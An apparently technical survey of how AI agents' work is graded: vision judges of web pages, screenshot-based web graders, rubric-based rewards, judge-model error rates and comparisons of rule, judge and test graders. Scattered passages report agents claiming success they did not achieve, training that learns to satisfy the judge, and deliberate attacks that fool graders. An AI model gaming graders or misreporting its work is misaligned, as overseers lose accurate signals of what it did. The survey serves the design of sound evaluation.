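*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 654 pairs of web pages that models had built from users' requests. Experts with software backgrounds marked the better page in each pair or called a tie. The judges received the code and, if they could process images, a screenshot of each page's opening view.

| Judge | Agreement when scoring pages separately | Agreement when comparing pairs |
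|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% |
| People | Not tested | 84.6% |

The best judge was useful, since always choosing the second page would have agreed with the experts 42% of the time, but it still fell well short of human agreement. Comparing two pages beat scoring each one separately by more than 8 points on average, which supports Xiaomi's use of comparison for open-ended design.

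Adding screenshots to the code raised agreement with the experts surprisingly little, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points across the five vision models tested. When comparing pairs, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 69.6% of the time from the code alone and 60.6% from the screenshots alone. A judge given both may therefore base its grades mostly on the code. The test used only one still image per page, so scrolled images or video might have helped more.

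A judge that scores several aspects of a page can call fewer draws than one that scores a single aspect. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), a judge that scored one dimension agreed with users' votes on 48.5% of pairs and called 28.5% draws. A judge that scored several dimensions agreed on 69.5% and called 8.5% draws. Disagreement barely changed, falling from 23.0% to 22.0%, so nearly all the gain in agreement came from fewer draws.

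Newer models have probably narrowed the gap with people. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving interfaces, with screenshots as evidence. The judge's false-pass rate was 43%. Adding one sentence that encouraged caution raised its agreement with the human majority vote from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The benchmark for human agreement was 0.72. Judging suggestions is a different task from judging finished pages, but the results show that both the model and its instructions affect how well a judge agrees with people.

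*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.93 between model and human scores on 50 tasks. Of the benchmark's 138 long tasks, 65 involve building games or web front ends. For these, Claude Sonnet 4 scores the code out of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the vision judge, scores screenshots and recordings, and the grader averages the two scores. The other tasks don't normally need the vision judge. The kappa covers the language-model judges together, so it doesn't show how reliable the vision judge is by itself.

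The figure may also be high because the criteria are measurable. One task is to make a board for Gomoku, a game in which players try to place five stones in a row. The board must be 640 ± 4 pixels wide, and a ring of 26 ± 3 pixels must mark the latest stone. People and models can agree on such measurements even if they would disagree about which board looks better.

Averaging the code and vision scores can hide a visible failure. AgencyBench's instructions reserve vision scores of 0 to 2 for missing evidence or a broken system. If the code score is 10 and the vision score is 2, the average is 6, which is the pass mark.

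### What sways a vision judge

A judge may favour a page because of its place in the prompt. Li, Zheng and colleagues showed each pair of pages in both orders and found that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 16.7% of pairs when asked for a direct preference. In nearly all of those cases, it chose whichever page came second. Telling the models to ignore the order did not remove the bias. Shuffling the order for every comparison keeps the agent from controlling its page's position, so this bias becomes closer to random error.

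Text is more dangerous because the agent can write it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that a plausible explanation changed judges' verdicts even when the image, question and answer stayed the same. On average, ordinary explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that judges also give too much weight to informative answers, and links this bias to their reliance on text.

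These experiments did not grade web pages, but agents often finish with a message describing their work. A message such as "I added a clear, accessible booking button" could influence a judge that should be checking the page for the button. The developer can withhold this message from the judge, but text on the page is harder to withhold because it is part of the design.

Judges can also be too literal. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe a page that needed a row for rating a "Demonstration" but labelled the row "Presentation". The instructions allowed equivalent wording, and people accepted the page, but a language model and an agent that could click through the page both rejected it. An audit should therefore include correct pages with unusual wording and layouts.

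### Checking a web task from screenshots

When an agent books a lane on a swimming pool's live website, the developer usually can't inspect the pool's database, so the grader has to work from what the agent saw and reported. WebGym grades most of its nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites this way. The exceptions are tasks for which the source dataset supplies a reference answer.

GPT-4o first writes a list of criteria for each task. After a rollout, it selects the screenshots with relevant evidence and leaves out detours and advertisements. It then checks the selected screenshots and the agent's final answer against each criterion. The reward is 1 if the rollout meets every criterion and 0 otherwise.

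The supplementary material for *WebGym* (2026) includes a task that asks which food groups a diet programme eliminates and why it eliminates each one. The agent listed the groups correctly but gave only general reasons. A judge given only the task description passed the answer, but failed it when given separate criteria for the groups and the reasons. A human reviewer also failed it.

Bai and colleagues compared the two methods with human labels on 80 rollouts, about half of which their grader had accepted. The criteria improved accuracy and precision (the share of accepted rollouts that were correct) for all three judge models. But some criteria were too strict, and GPT-4o in particular rejected correct rollouts more often. The sample is also too small to rule out a meaningful rate of false passes. Even if all 40 or so accepted rollouts had been correct, the upper confidence limit on the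 false-pass rate among accepted rollouts would be about 7%.

Requiring a rollout to meet every criterion makes false fails more likely on complex tasks. One WebGym task about finding a piano concert has nine criteria. If a judge wrongly rejected each satisfied criterion 5% of the time, independently of the others, it would reject 37% of fully correct rollouts.

This strictness suits the training method that Bai and colleagues used, which made the actions in accepted rollouts more likely and ignored rejected rollouts. A false pass therefore did more harm than a false fail, because it trained the model to repeat the actions of a failed rollout, while a false fail only discarded a successful one.

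Training with WebGym raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open vision model, from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 tasks from websites absent from the training set. GPT-5 solved 29.8% of a sample of 300 of those tasks. All the training comparisons used the same judge, so they don't show how much its criteria helped. Shortening the step limit alone added nearly 5 points. The test also used WebGym's evaluation method, so some of the gain could come from learning to satisfy that kind of judge.

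Bai and colleagues also used screenshots to discourage repetition. If the screen looked identical after an action, they dropped that step from training, even when the rollout succeeded. The model peaked at 34.5% with this rule and 33.0% without it, a small difference given how few runs they made. The rule could also discard a useful action that has no visible effect, such as saving a form.

### What screenshots miss

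Interaction by the grader can reveal some faults that the initial screenshots don't show.

| Blind spot | Example on the pool's site | What the grader can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State behind the screen | The page displays "Booked" but stores nothing | Reload the site and look for the booking, or use a state check | Another page load, or database access |
| Controls that do nothing | The "Book" button has no effect | Click it and capture the result | A script for each task, or a clicking agent that makes errors |
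| Content outside the view | Prices overlap at the bottom of the page or on a phone | Scroll, open menus and repeat at phone width | Several times as many images |
| Accessibility | A screen reader can't identify the button | Run an accessibility checker and navigate with the keyboard | Little computing, but incomplete coverage |
| Taste | Some visitors find the page cheerful and others find it childish | Interaction can't settle this | Opinions from the intended visitors |

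A script is the more predictable way to click through a page. In AgencyBench's Gomoku task, the script places stones on H8 and H9, tries H9 again, and checks that the game refuses the third move. The task tells the agent what to name the page's buttons and which functions to provide, because otherwise the script could reject a working game that used different names.

A clicking agent can handle unfamiliar pages, but it may fail to operate a control that works. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested this on 502 checks of whether a page could perform a particular task. The precision, recall and accuracy they report imply these error rates:

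| Grader | Evidence | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Clicks through the page | 19% | 30% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reads the code | 44% | 10% | 75.1% |

The two graders have the same accuracy, but the one that reads code accepts more than twice the share of broken functions, so the clicking agent is safer when false passes are the main concern. It also requires far more computation. WebGym's system took 30 minutes to collect 1,800 rollouts averaging 13 steps, using 128 processors and 24 high-end GPUs. At that rate, clicking through the 3,300 or so design rollouts in one of Xiaomi's updates would take nearly an hour. A developer could reduce this time by testing only pages that have already passed checks requiring less computation.

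A grader needs more than an image of the page to judge accessibility. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, note that tools such as axe-core and Lighthouse need few resources but mainly catch faults that a program can check mechanically, such as an image with no text description. They trained a small vision model to detect violations of 19 design principles on generated pages, raising its F1 score from 36% to 84%. However, they had planted the violations and kept only those that another model could detect visually. The score therefore doesn't show how well the model would detect the faults that agents make, and it excludes faults that are invisible in an image.

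Clicking through a page can't settle differences in taste. Before Li, Zheng and colleagues introduced detailed criteria, two experts agreed on 65.0% of page pairs, or 91.3% when ties were left out, so much of the disagreement was about whether one page was clearly better. With the criteria, agreement including ties rose to 92.0%. The criteria made the labels more consistent partly by deciding in advance what should count, and a page's visitors may care about different things. A developer who wants a page to appeal to its visitors needs to collect some of their preferences and check the judge against those.

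## Grading knowledge work with rubrics and a judge model

Accountants can usually agree on whether a cash forecast adds up and whether the advice follows from it, even though people may never agree on whether a web page looks cheerful. A rubric lists expectations like the accountants' so that a judge model can check them one at a time.

### Writing the criteria

Suppose a bakery's owner asks an agent for a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's cash and a one-page memo on how to pay for a new oven. In the correct forecast, the bakery is €6,000 short in August but ends December with €14,200. The rubric might contain these criteria:

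| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The spreadsheet's cash balance for the end of December is €14,200 | 5 |
| Changing the monthly rent in the spreadsheet changes the December balance | 4 |
| The memo names August as the month when cash is lowest | 3 |
| The memo recommends a way to cover the €6,000 shortfall | 5 |
| The memo states that the bank has approved a loan | −3 |

Each criterion covers one yes-or-no question. "The memo is clear and identifies the main risks" would cover two and leave the judge to decide which risks are the main ones. The criteria also include the expected figures, so the judge doesn't have to work out the forecast itself. The fourth criterion doesn't require the memo to recommend a loan, because postponing the oven might be equally good advice.

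Code can check the first two criteria, but others, such as the fourth, need a judge. Xiaomi's professional tasks also combine these two kinds of criteria.

Even experts write some criteria that are ambiguous or impossible to verify. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected human-written rubrics for research reports and coding agents, and removed about 6% of the criteria for these reasons. For example, a criterion that asks for the "most up-to-date" information can't be verified if it doesn't specify a date.

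A language model can write rubrics more cheaply, but it may copy mistakes from the task. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions. One question is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the word and gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so a model that questioned the term in its answer might lose credit.

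Negative criteria need particular care. The bakery rubric subtracts 3 points from a memo that falsely claims the bank has approved a loan. A developer could instead award 3 points to every memo that doesn't make the claim. Either way, a memo without the claim scores 3 points higher than an otherwise identical memo with it, but the second version also gives 3 points to an empty memo.

Giving a negative weight to a criterion that is satisfied by avoiding a mistake reverses the reward. One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubrics gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that a chemistry answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility constants. Code that adds the weights of all satisfied criteria would take a point from answers that avoid the mistake. Their training runs used positive weights for such criteria, so this problem did not arise there.

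### Trying the rubric on real work

Before training, a developer can use a draft rubric to grade rollouts from a weak agent and a strong one. For example, each agent might attempt the bakery task 20 times, and experts might confirm that the strong agent's work is usually better.

| Draft criterion | Weak agent meets it | Strong agent meets it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The December balance is correct | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Keep it |
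| The memo has a title | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Drop it, unless agents might stop adding titles |
| The memo discusses liquidity | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Check whether it rewards jargon |
| The memo recommends a loan of exactly €6,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Read the memos, since the criterion may be too strict |

A criterion that every rollout meets doesn't distinguish between them. If the weak agent meets a criterion more often than the stronger one, the developer should find out why, though the criterion isn't necessarily wrong. In this case, weaker memos may use the word "liquidity" without explaining when the bakery runs out of money.

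After each revision, the developer can regrade the same rollouts and read those whose scores changed most. The developer can also grade fake solutions like the ones Xiaomi wrote. For the bakery, one might be a spreadsheet with only the right December balance typed in. The second criterion should reject it.

### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues calculate the reward as a weighted average. For a task *x* and an answer *ŷ*, it is

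$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where *k* is the number of criteria, *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The formula needs an adjustment for negative weights. The bakery's weights add up to 14, but a perfect memo earns 17 points, which would give a reward of 1.21. Dividing by the positive weights alone fixes this. A memo that meets every positive criterion except the second then earns 13/17, or 0.76, and adding the false claim about the bank lowers this to 10/17, or 0.59.

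In the alternative they tested, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. This avoids choosing exact weights, but it doesn't show which criteria lowered the rating.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with both methods, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The overall rating gave the best results. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, it had relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, which has health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem.

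A separate experiment compared sources of rubrics. All three rubric runs used the overall rating.

| Source of the reward | Score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
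| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Most of the benefit of a rubric came from knowing what a good answer contains. Rubrics the model wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as rubrics written by human experts. Rubrics written without a reference answer worked barely better than grading against a reference answer with no rubric.

The range of criteria in a rubric mattered more than their weights. In another set of runs, removing the importance labels changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Using one list of general criteria for every question also did worse than writing a rubric for each question.

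Averaging the criteria allows smaller successes to offset a serious mistake. One sample rubric concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a total dose of 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because rapid correction is risky. An answer that recommended all 780 could still meet the criteria for using the formula, taking the patient's data into account and recognising how severe the condition is. With the weights used in training, it would earn 2.0 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.38. If the other answers in its group scored lower, training would reinforce it.

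*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by labelling some criteria essential. An answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, it earns the weighted sum. But an answer also earns nothing if the grader wrongly fails it on one essential criterion, so only criteria that the grader can check reliably should be labelled essential.

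### Letting the judge open the files

A judge that reads only the bakery memo can't tell whether the spreadsheet contains formulas. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of giving judges access to such evidence. Its dataset, BankerVerifierBench, contains one rollout for each of 24 investment-banking tasks, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger. The rubrics have 67 to 128 criteria each, 2,464 in total. Two practising bankers independently checked every criterion against the original files and agreed 92.1% of the time (kappa 0.82). A senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The rollouts met 66.3% of the criteria.

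They tested four graders on this dataset and on 396 criteria from personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages. All four used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge model.

| Grader | What the judge inspects | Errors, banking | Errors, assistant tasks | Cost of grading the 24 banking rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The record of the rollout, but not the finished files | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
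| Archipelago | Text extracted from files that changed | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, following a planned workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |
| Gandalf | Files and tools, choosing what to open for each criterion | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |

Gandalf is Dücker and colleagues' own grader. It starts after the agent has finished and works on a copy of the agent's files, so it can't change the original work. The judge can open a spreadsheet, run code on it and look up data with the agent's tools. It normally grades half a rubric in one session, so it can reuse what it has already found. AutoRubric is expensive because it sends the whole record again for every criterion. The researchers stopped testing it with GPT-5.4 after one task cost $189.

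On the banking tasks, Gandalf's F1 on unmet criteria was 0.864 and Archipelago's was 0.852. That difference is within the margin of error, but Gandalf cost about one-fifth as much. With GPT-5.4-Mini as the judge, Gandalf's F1 was much higher than Archipelago's, 0.883 to 0.742. RewardKit, which another team developed at the same time, also lets its judge explore the files. It scored 0.884 with the same model and cost less than Gandalf. The results therefore support letting a judge choose which files to open more than they support Gandalf in particular.

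Archipelago's extracted text worked well for banking documents but poorly for the assistant tasks, which required checking whether an agent had sent a message or created a calendar event. AutoRubric did much better on those tasks because its record includes the agent's tool calls and their results.

Some criteria remained difficult even with access to the files. Gandalf misjudged 4.8% of criteria that compare a figure with a stated value, but 15.4% of those that trace a value from one part of the work to another and 16.1% of those about visual presentation. In the bakery task, the judge would probably be more reliable at checking the December balance than at checking whether every figure in the memo matches the spreadsheet.

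### Choosing a judge model

The choice of judge model changes which errors the grader makes. The rates below are calculated from Dücker and colleagues' error counts for three models running Gandalf on the banking criteria. A false pass is an unmet criterion that the judge accepts, and *J* is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, as before.

| Judge model | F1 on unmet criteria | False passes | False fails | *J* | Cost |
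|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% | 0.79 | $9.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.86 | $49.46 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% | 0.81 | $19.83 |

GPT-6.1-Sol has the lowest F1, but it accepts about one-fifth as many unmet criteria as Gemini 3 Flash and has a slightly higher *J*. It may be safer than Gemini 3 Flash for training, because systematic false passes can do more lasting damage than false fails.

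Giving the judge a guide to banking conventions did not measurably improve F1. The guide made Gemini 3 Flash stricter, so it caught more unmet criteria but also rejected more criteria that the work had met. The guide may have added little because many criteria already state the expected value.

These error rates come from one rollout per task by either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5. They may not hold for a stronger agent, or for one that has learned to get high scores from the judge. Dücker and colleagues did not train a model with any of the graders.

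### Where judges misread criteria

Peng and colleagues tested 18 judge models on 2,458 human-labeled criteria. Some criteria applied to research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and the rest to records of coding agents' work, which averaged 49,400 tokens. The coding criteria included, for example, whether the agent used its tools properly and followed the project's rules.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + *J*)/2, so *J* can be calculated directly from the reported scores.

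| Judge | Research reports | *J* | Coding records | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 0.89 | 86.5% | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 0.84 | 84.3% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 0.83 | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 0.83 | 89.4% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 0.76 | 71.6% | 0.43 |
| People | 94.5% | 0.89 | 90.5% | 0.81 |

On research reports, the best judge matched people, and even a small model did fairly well. On the coding records, which were seven times as long, the small model's *J* fell to about half that of the best judge, so a judge that works on short reports may not work on much longer records.

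Judges made two main kinds of mistake. The first was accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. In the bakery task, a judge might accept a memo that mentions the August shortfall but recommends nothing. The second was adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. A judge might reject a memo for not using the word "shortfall", even though it advises postponing the oven.

A judge can also confuse a criterion with something similar. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to reveal a password-like key. The agent refuses, but quotes a secret instruction while explaining why. The criterion is whether the agent kept its instructions secret, and the judge marks it as met because the agent refused to reveal the key.

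The best judge models tend to make different mistakes. On average, pairs of the three leading judges shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding records. Their strictness also changed with the task. GPT-5.4 often added requirements when judging coding records, but accepted incomplete reasoning in research reports. A developer therefore can't correct for a judge's strictness without measuring its errors on the same task.

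Telling a judge model to be strict can help one model and harm another, so the effect is hard to predict. On coding records, an instruction to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The tests used only a fifth of the dataset, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Asking about several criteria at once costs less, but it can make the judge less accurate. Peng and colleagues found that every judge they tested became less accurate on coding records when one call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. In Gandalf, however, F1 was 0.880 with 16 criteria per session and 0.870 with four, although using four cost almost three times as much. This may be because Gandalf's judge can return to the files for each criterion, while a judge making a single call has to answer every question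 from one reading of the record.

### Grading the same work twice

A judge model may give different verdicts on the same work. Suppose a judge errs at random on 9.2% of criteria, Gandalf's overall error rate on the banking tasks. If a rubric has 100 equally weighted criteria, two equally good rollouts would receive scores about 3 percentage points apart on average. With five criteria, the average gap would be about 12 points. Longer rubrics therefore reduce the effect of random errors on the score, as long as the errors on different criteria are independent.

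Repeated votes can also reduce random errors. If a judge has a 10% chance of misjudging a criterion each time, the majority of three independent votes is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. But if the judge misinterprets the criterion, it will make the same mistake in most of the votes. In Peng and colleagues' tests, voting improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes, and most of the remaining errors were ones the judge made consistently.

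To see how much random variation matters, a developer can regrade some rollouts several times and compare the spread of each one's scores with the differences between rollouts. Suppose one bakery memo's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across repeated gradings, and the scores of the 16 memos in its group have a standard deviation of 0.06. The variance from regrading is then 0.0025, or 69% of the group's variance of 0.0036, so most of the apparent difference between the memos is noise.

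Comparing grades from two different judge models can help reveal persistent errors that regrading with the same model can't, because the leading models share relatively few mistakes. Experts can then review the criteria on which the two models disagree.

### Training agents on rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained models to answer questions, which requires no tools. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026) used rubrics to train a customer support agent. Its environment, CoreCraft, simulates an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. The agent has 23 tools for tasks such as searching orders, processing returns and checking whether parts fit together.

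Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics. One criterion requires the agent to notice that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. A judge model checked the agent's final response, and the reward was the unweighted share of rubric criteria that the response met. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in a single pass, with 16 rollouts per task.

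| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 held-out CoreCraft tasks, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |

The improvement on CoreCraft amounts to about 17 of the 150 tasks. That test used the same kind of rubric as the training, so some of the gain could come from learning to satisfy the judge. Toolathlon is stronger evidence because it checks the results of the agent's actions by running code. The agent solved 10 of its 108 tasks in all three attempts before training and 19 afterward.

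The training reward was more lenient than the test. A rollout that met nine of ten criteria earned 0.9 in training but counted as a failure in testing. This partial credit lets the agent learn from tasks it can't yet complete, but it also means the average reward could be 0.9 even if few rollouts met every criterion.

Mehta and colleagues argue that their judge is reliable because the criteria are specific and factual, but they report no comparison with human labels. They also didn't train a second model with simpler rubrics or a different grader, so they can't show how much the rubrics contributed. A judge that checks only the final response can't confirm what the agent did. If the agent writes that it has processed a return, the grader needs the shop's database or the record of tool calls to verify it.

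Scale also reports a gain in a tool-use run, where the pass rate at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Scale and Surge AI, which built CoreCraft, both sell this kind of training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that it works.

### When scores rise and the work gets worse

A rubric score may rise because the judge gives more false passes rather than because the work improves, as in the medical training run that Gupta and Joshi describe. For example, if a judge accepts partial evidence, an agent can learn to mention every topic in the rubric without completing any of the work.

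Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images, and tried to leave the judge fewer decisions that an agent could exploit. If a rubric criterion depends on a definite value, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the answer and code compares it with the correct one. The judge grades only the criteria that need interpretation.

The model that extracts the value is not given the correct one. Suppose the bakery memo says that cash is lowest in July, but the correct answer is August. A model that had been given the answer might report "August" without reading the memo carefully. Without the answer, it has to find the month in the text, and the code then rejects July. Yu and colleagues also withhold the original image from both the extractor and the judge, so that neither can answer the question itself and credit the agent for it.

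To test these precautions, they wrote 1,000 bad answers. Some never gave a final answer, some were irrelevant, some were wrong but plausible, and some were deliberate attempts to fool the grader. The table gives the false-pass rates for three of these four kinds and the accuracy on ordinary answers.

| Grader | Ordinary answers judged correctly | False passes: no final answer | False passes: plausible but wrong | False passes: deliberate attack |
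|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge can see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Extractor can see the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No comparison by code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

These graders are about equally accurate on ordinary answers. The version without the code comparison has the highest accuracy, but it accepts more of every kind of bad answer in the table. An audit of typical rollouts would not have revealed this difference. The full method reduces the problem but still accepts 18% of the deliberate attacks.

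The judge also needed training. It handled 71.7% of criteria correctly before reinforcement learning and 95.0% after. Handling a criterion correctly included choosing the right method and producing usable output. The labels came from votes by several stronger models, so these figures measure agreement with those models, not with people.

Yu and colleagues compared their complete method with training only on whether the final answer was correct. Across three training sets, the average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with rubrics. They chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on those same benchmarks, which may inflate both results. The two methods also differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding information or comparing values with code.

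One of those changes stretches small differences between the scores in a group. If every answer scores above the passing threshold on a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. This is useful when code measures how closely a transcription matches the original, because a transcription that scores 0.99 really is better than one that scores 0.91. The same step could turn random variation in a judge's verdicts into a large difference in reward.

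Even a judge that applies every criterion perfectly can reward bad work if the rubric leaves something out. The bakery rubric doesn't limit the number of recommendations, so an agent could advise the owner to take a loan, extend the overdraft, postpone the oven and dismiss a baker, all in the same memo. The memo would meet the criterion about covering the shortfall, but it wouldn't help the owner decide. It would still get full marks after regrading, voting or a switch to a better judge. The developer can ask experts to review high-scoring memos without seeing the rubric, then add criteria for the faults they find, such as "the memo recommends one course of action".

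## Choosing and combining graders for a single task

The bakery task needs two graders, because code can check the December balance but a judge has to read the memo. For many other tasks, the developer has a choice. A rule or a judge model could check whether an agent ordered the right product, and tests or a rubric could score a patch. Several research teams have run different graders on the same work, which makes the graders' errors easier to compare.

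### Rules and judges on the same web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 rollouts from four models on five benchmarks of web tasks, such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating an IT department's schedule. Experts labelled each rollout as a success or a failure. A second expert relabelled some of them and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time. The researchers then compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of each benchmark's rule checks and of 12 judges.

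| Grader | Accepted rollouts that were correct | Correct rollouts accepted | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 10.2% |

The rules rejected nearly half of the correct rollouts. In one task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only those three words by themselves, so it rejected the answer.

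The judges more often made the opposite mistake, crediting agents with things they had not done. One agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It only put the cereal in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. A check of the shop's orders would have caught this error. In another rollout, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge accepted the claim.

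Because the graders scored the same rollouts, the table's figures imply that the GPT-4o judge accepted about 3.3 times as many wrong rollouts as the rules did, although the first column isn't itself the false-pass rate. If 30% of rollouts were correct, the rules would have a false-pass rate of about 5% and a *J* of 0.51, and the judge would have a false-pass rate of about 15% and a *J* of 0.68. The judge would then score correct work further above wrong work on average, but the rules would make fewer of the false passes that did lasting damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

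The ranking of graders can also change with the task. On AssistantBench, which uses live websites, only 25% of the rollouts that the rules accepted were correct, compared with 78% of those the GPT-4o judge accepted. That set has only 33 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

These judges are models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks*, from researchers at Microsoft, describes a judge with a false-pass rate near zero, compared with at least 45% for the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark and at least 22% for WebJudge. The Microsoft judge uses criteria that don't overlap and scores the process separately from the outcome.

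### One wrong number in an office document

In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues examined graders for agents that operate office software. They work at Scale AI, which builds training environments for such agents. Coding models had written 603 programs to grade the tasks, and every program gave its reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document, which would make the document useless in practice.

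None of the 38 programs failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it a score of 1.0. The other 13 marked at least one item wrong, but they averaged many items, so the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. In a rubric of 50 equally weighted items, for example, one wrong item lowers the score by 2%. A financial report with the wrong total and a slightly better layout could therefore outscore a correct one.

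Judges had different problems. One gave a reference memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the files for it had extracted the text but not the charts. The judge still passed the criteria about the charts, while noting that it couldn't verify them. When the researchers added a vision model to read the charts, the memo's score rose to 0.98. The new grader also detected that an agent had drawn a loss as a gain, and gave that agent's work 0.35. Another judge scored three copies of the same work 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

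Shi and colleagues recommend starting with criteria written by people, turning each one into code if code can check it accurately, and having the judge grade the rest. Before using a new check, the developer should give it a deliberately damaged document and confirm that the score falls. When the researchers compared their programs and judge on the same work, the two agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. That figure excludes items the judge had failed, so it can't show how often the programs would wrongly pass work.

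They also found a grader that gave separate credit for the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and slides. An agent could earn most of the reward by getting a few numbers right, regardless of how the developer thought the rubric was weighted. A developer should merge criteria that depend on the same fact before choosing weights.

### Tests, rubrics and reward models on the same patches

A model can grade a patch against a rubric instead of running tests. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and write a rubric for the fix. The criteria covered whether the patch changed the right files, met the request, avoided cheating and would run properly. GPT-5 then graded each patch against the rubric without running any code.

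They compared this with other graders on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two models each produced 16 patches per task, each grader selected the patch it rated highest, and the project's hidden tests determined whether that patch was correct.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B's patches | Qwen3-Coder's patches |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
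| GPT-5's estimate of whether the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by Claude | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

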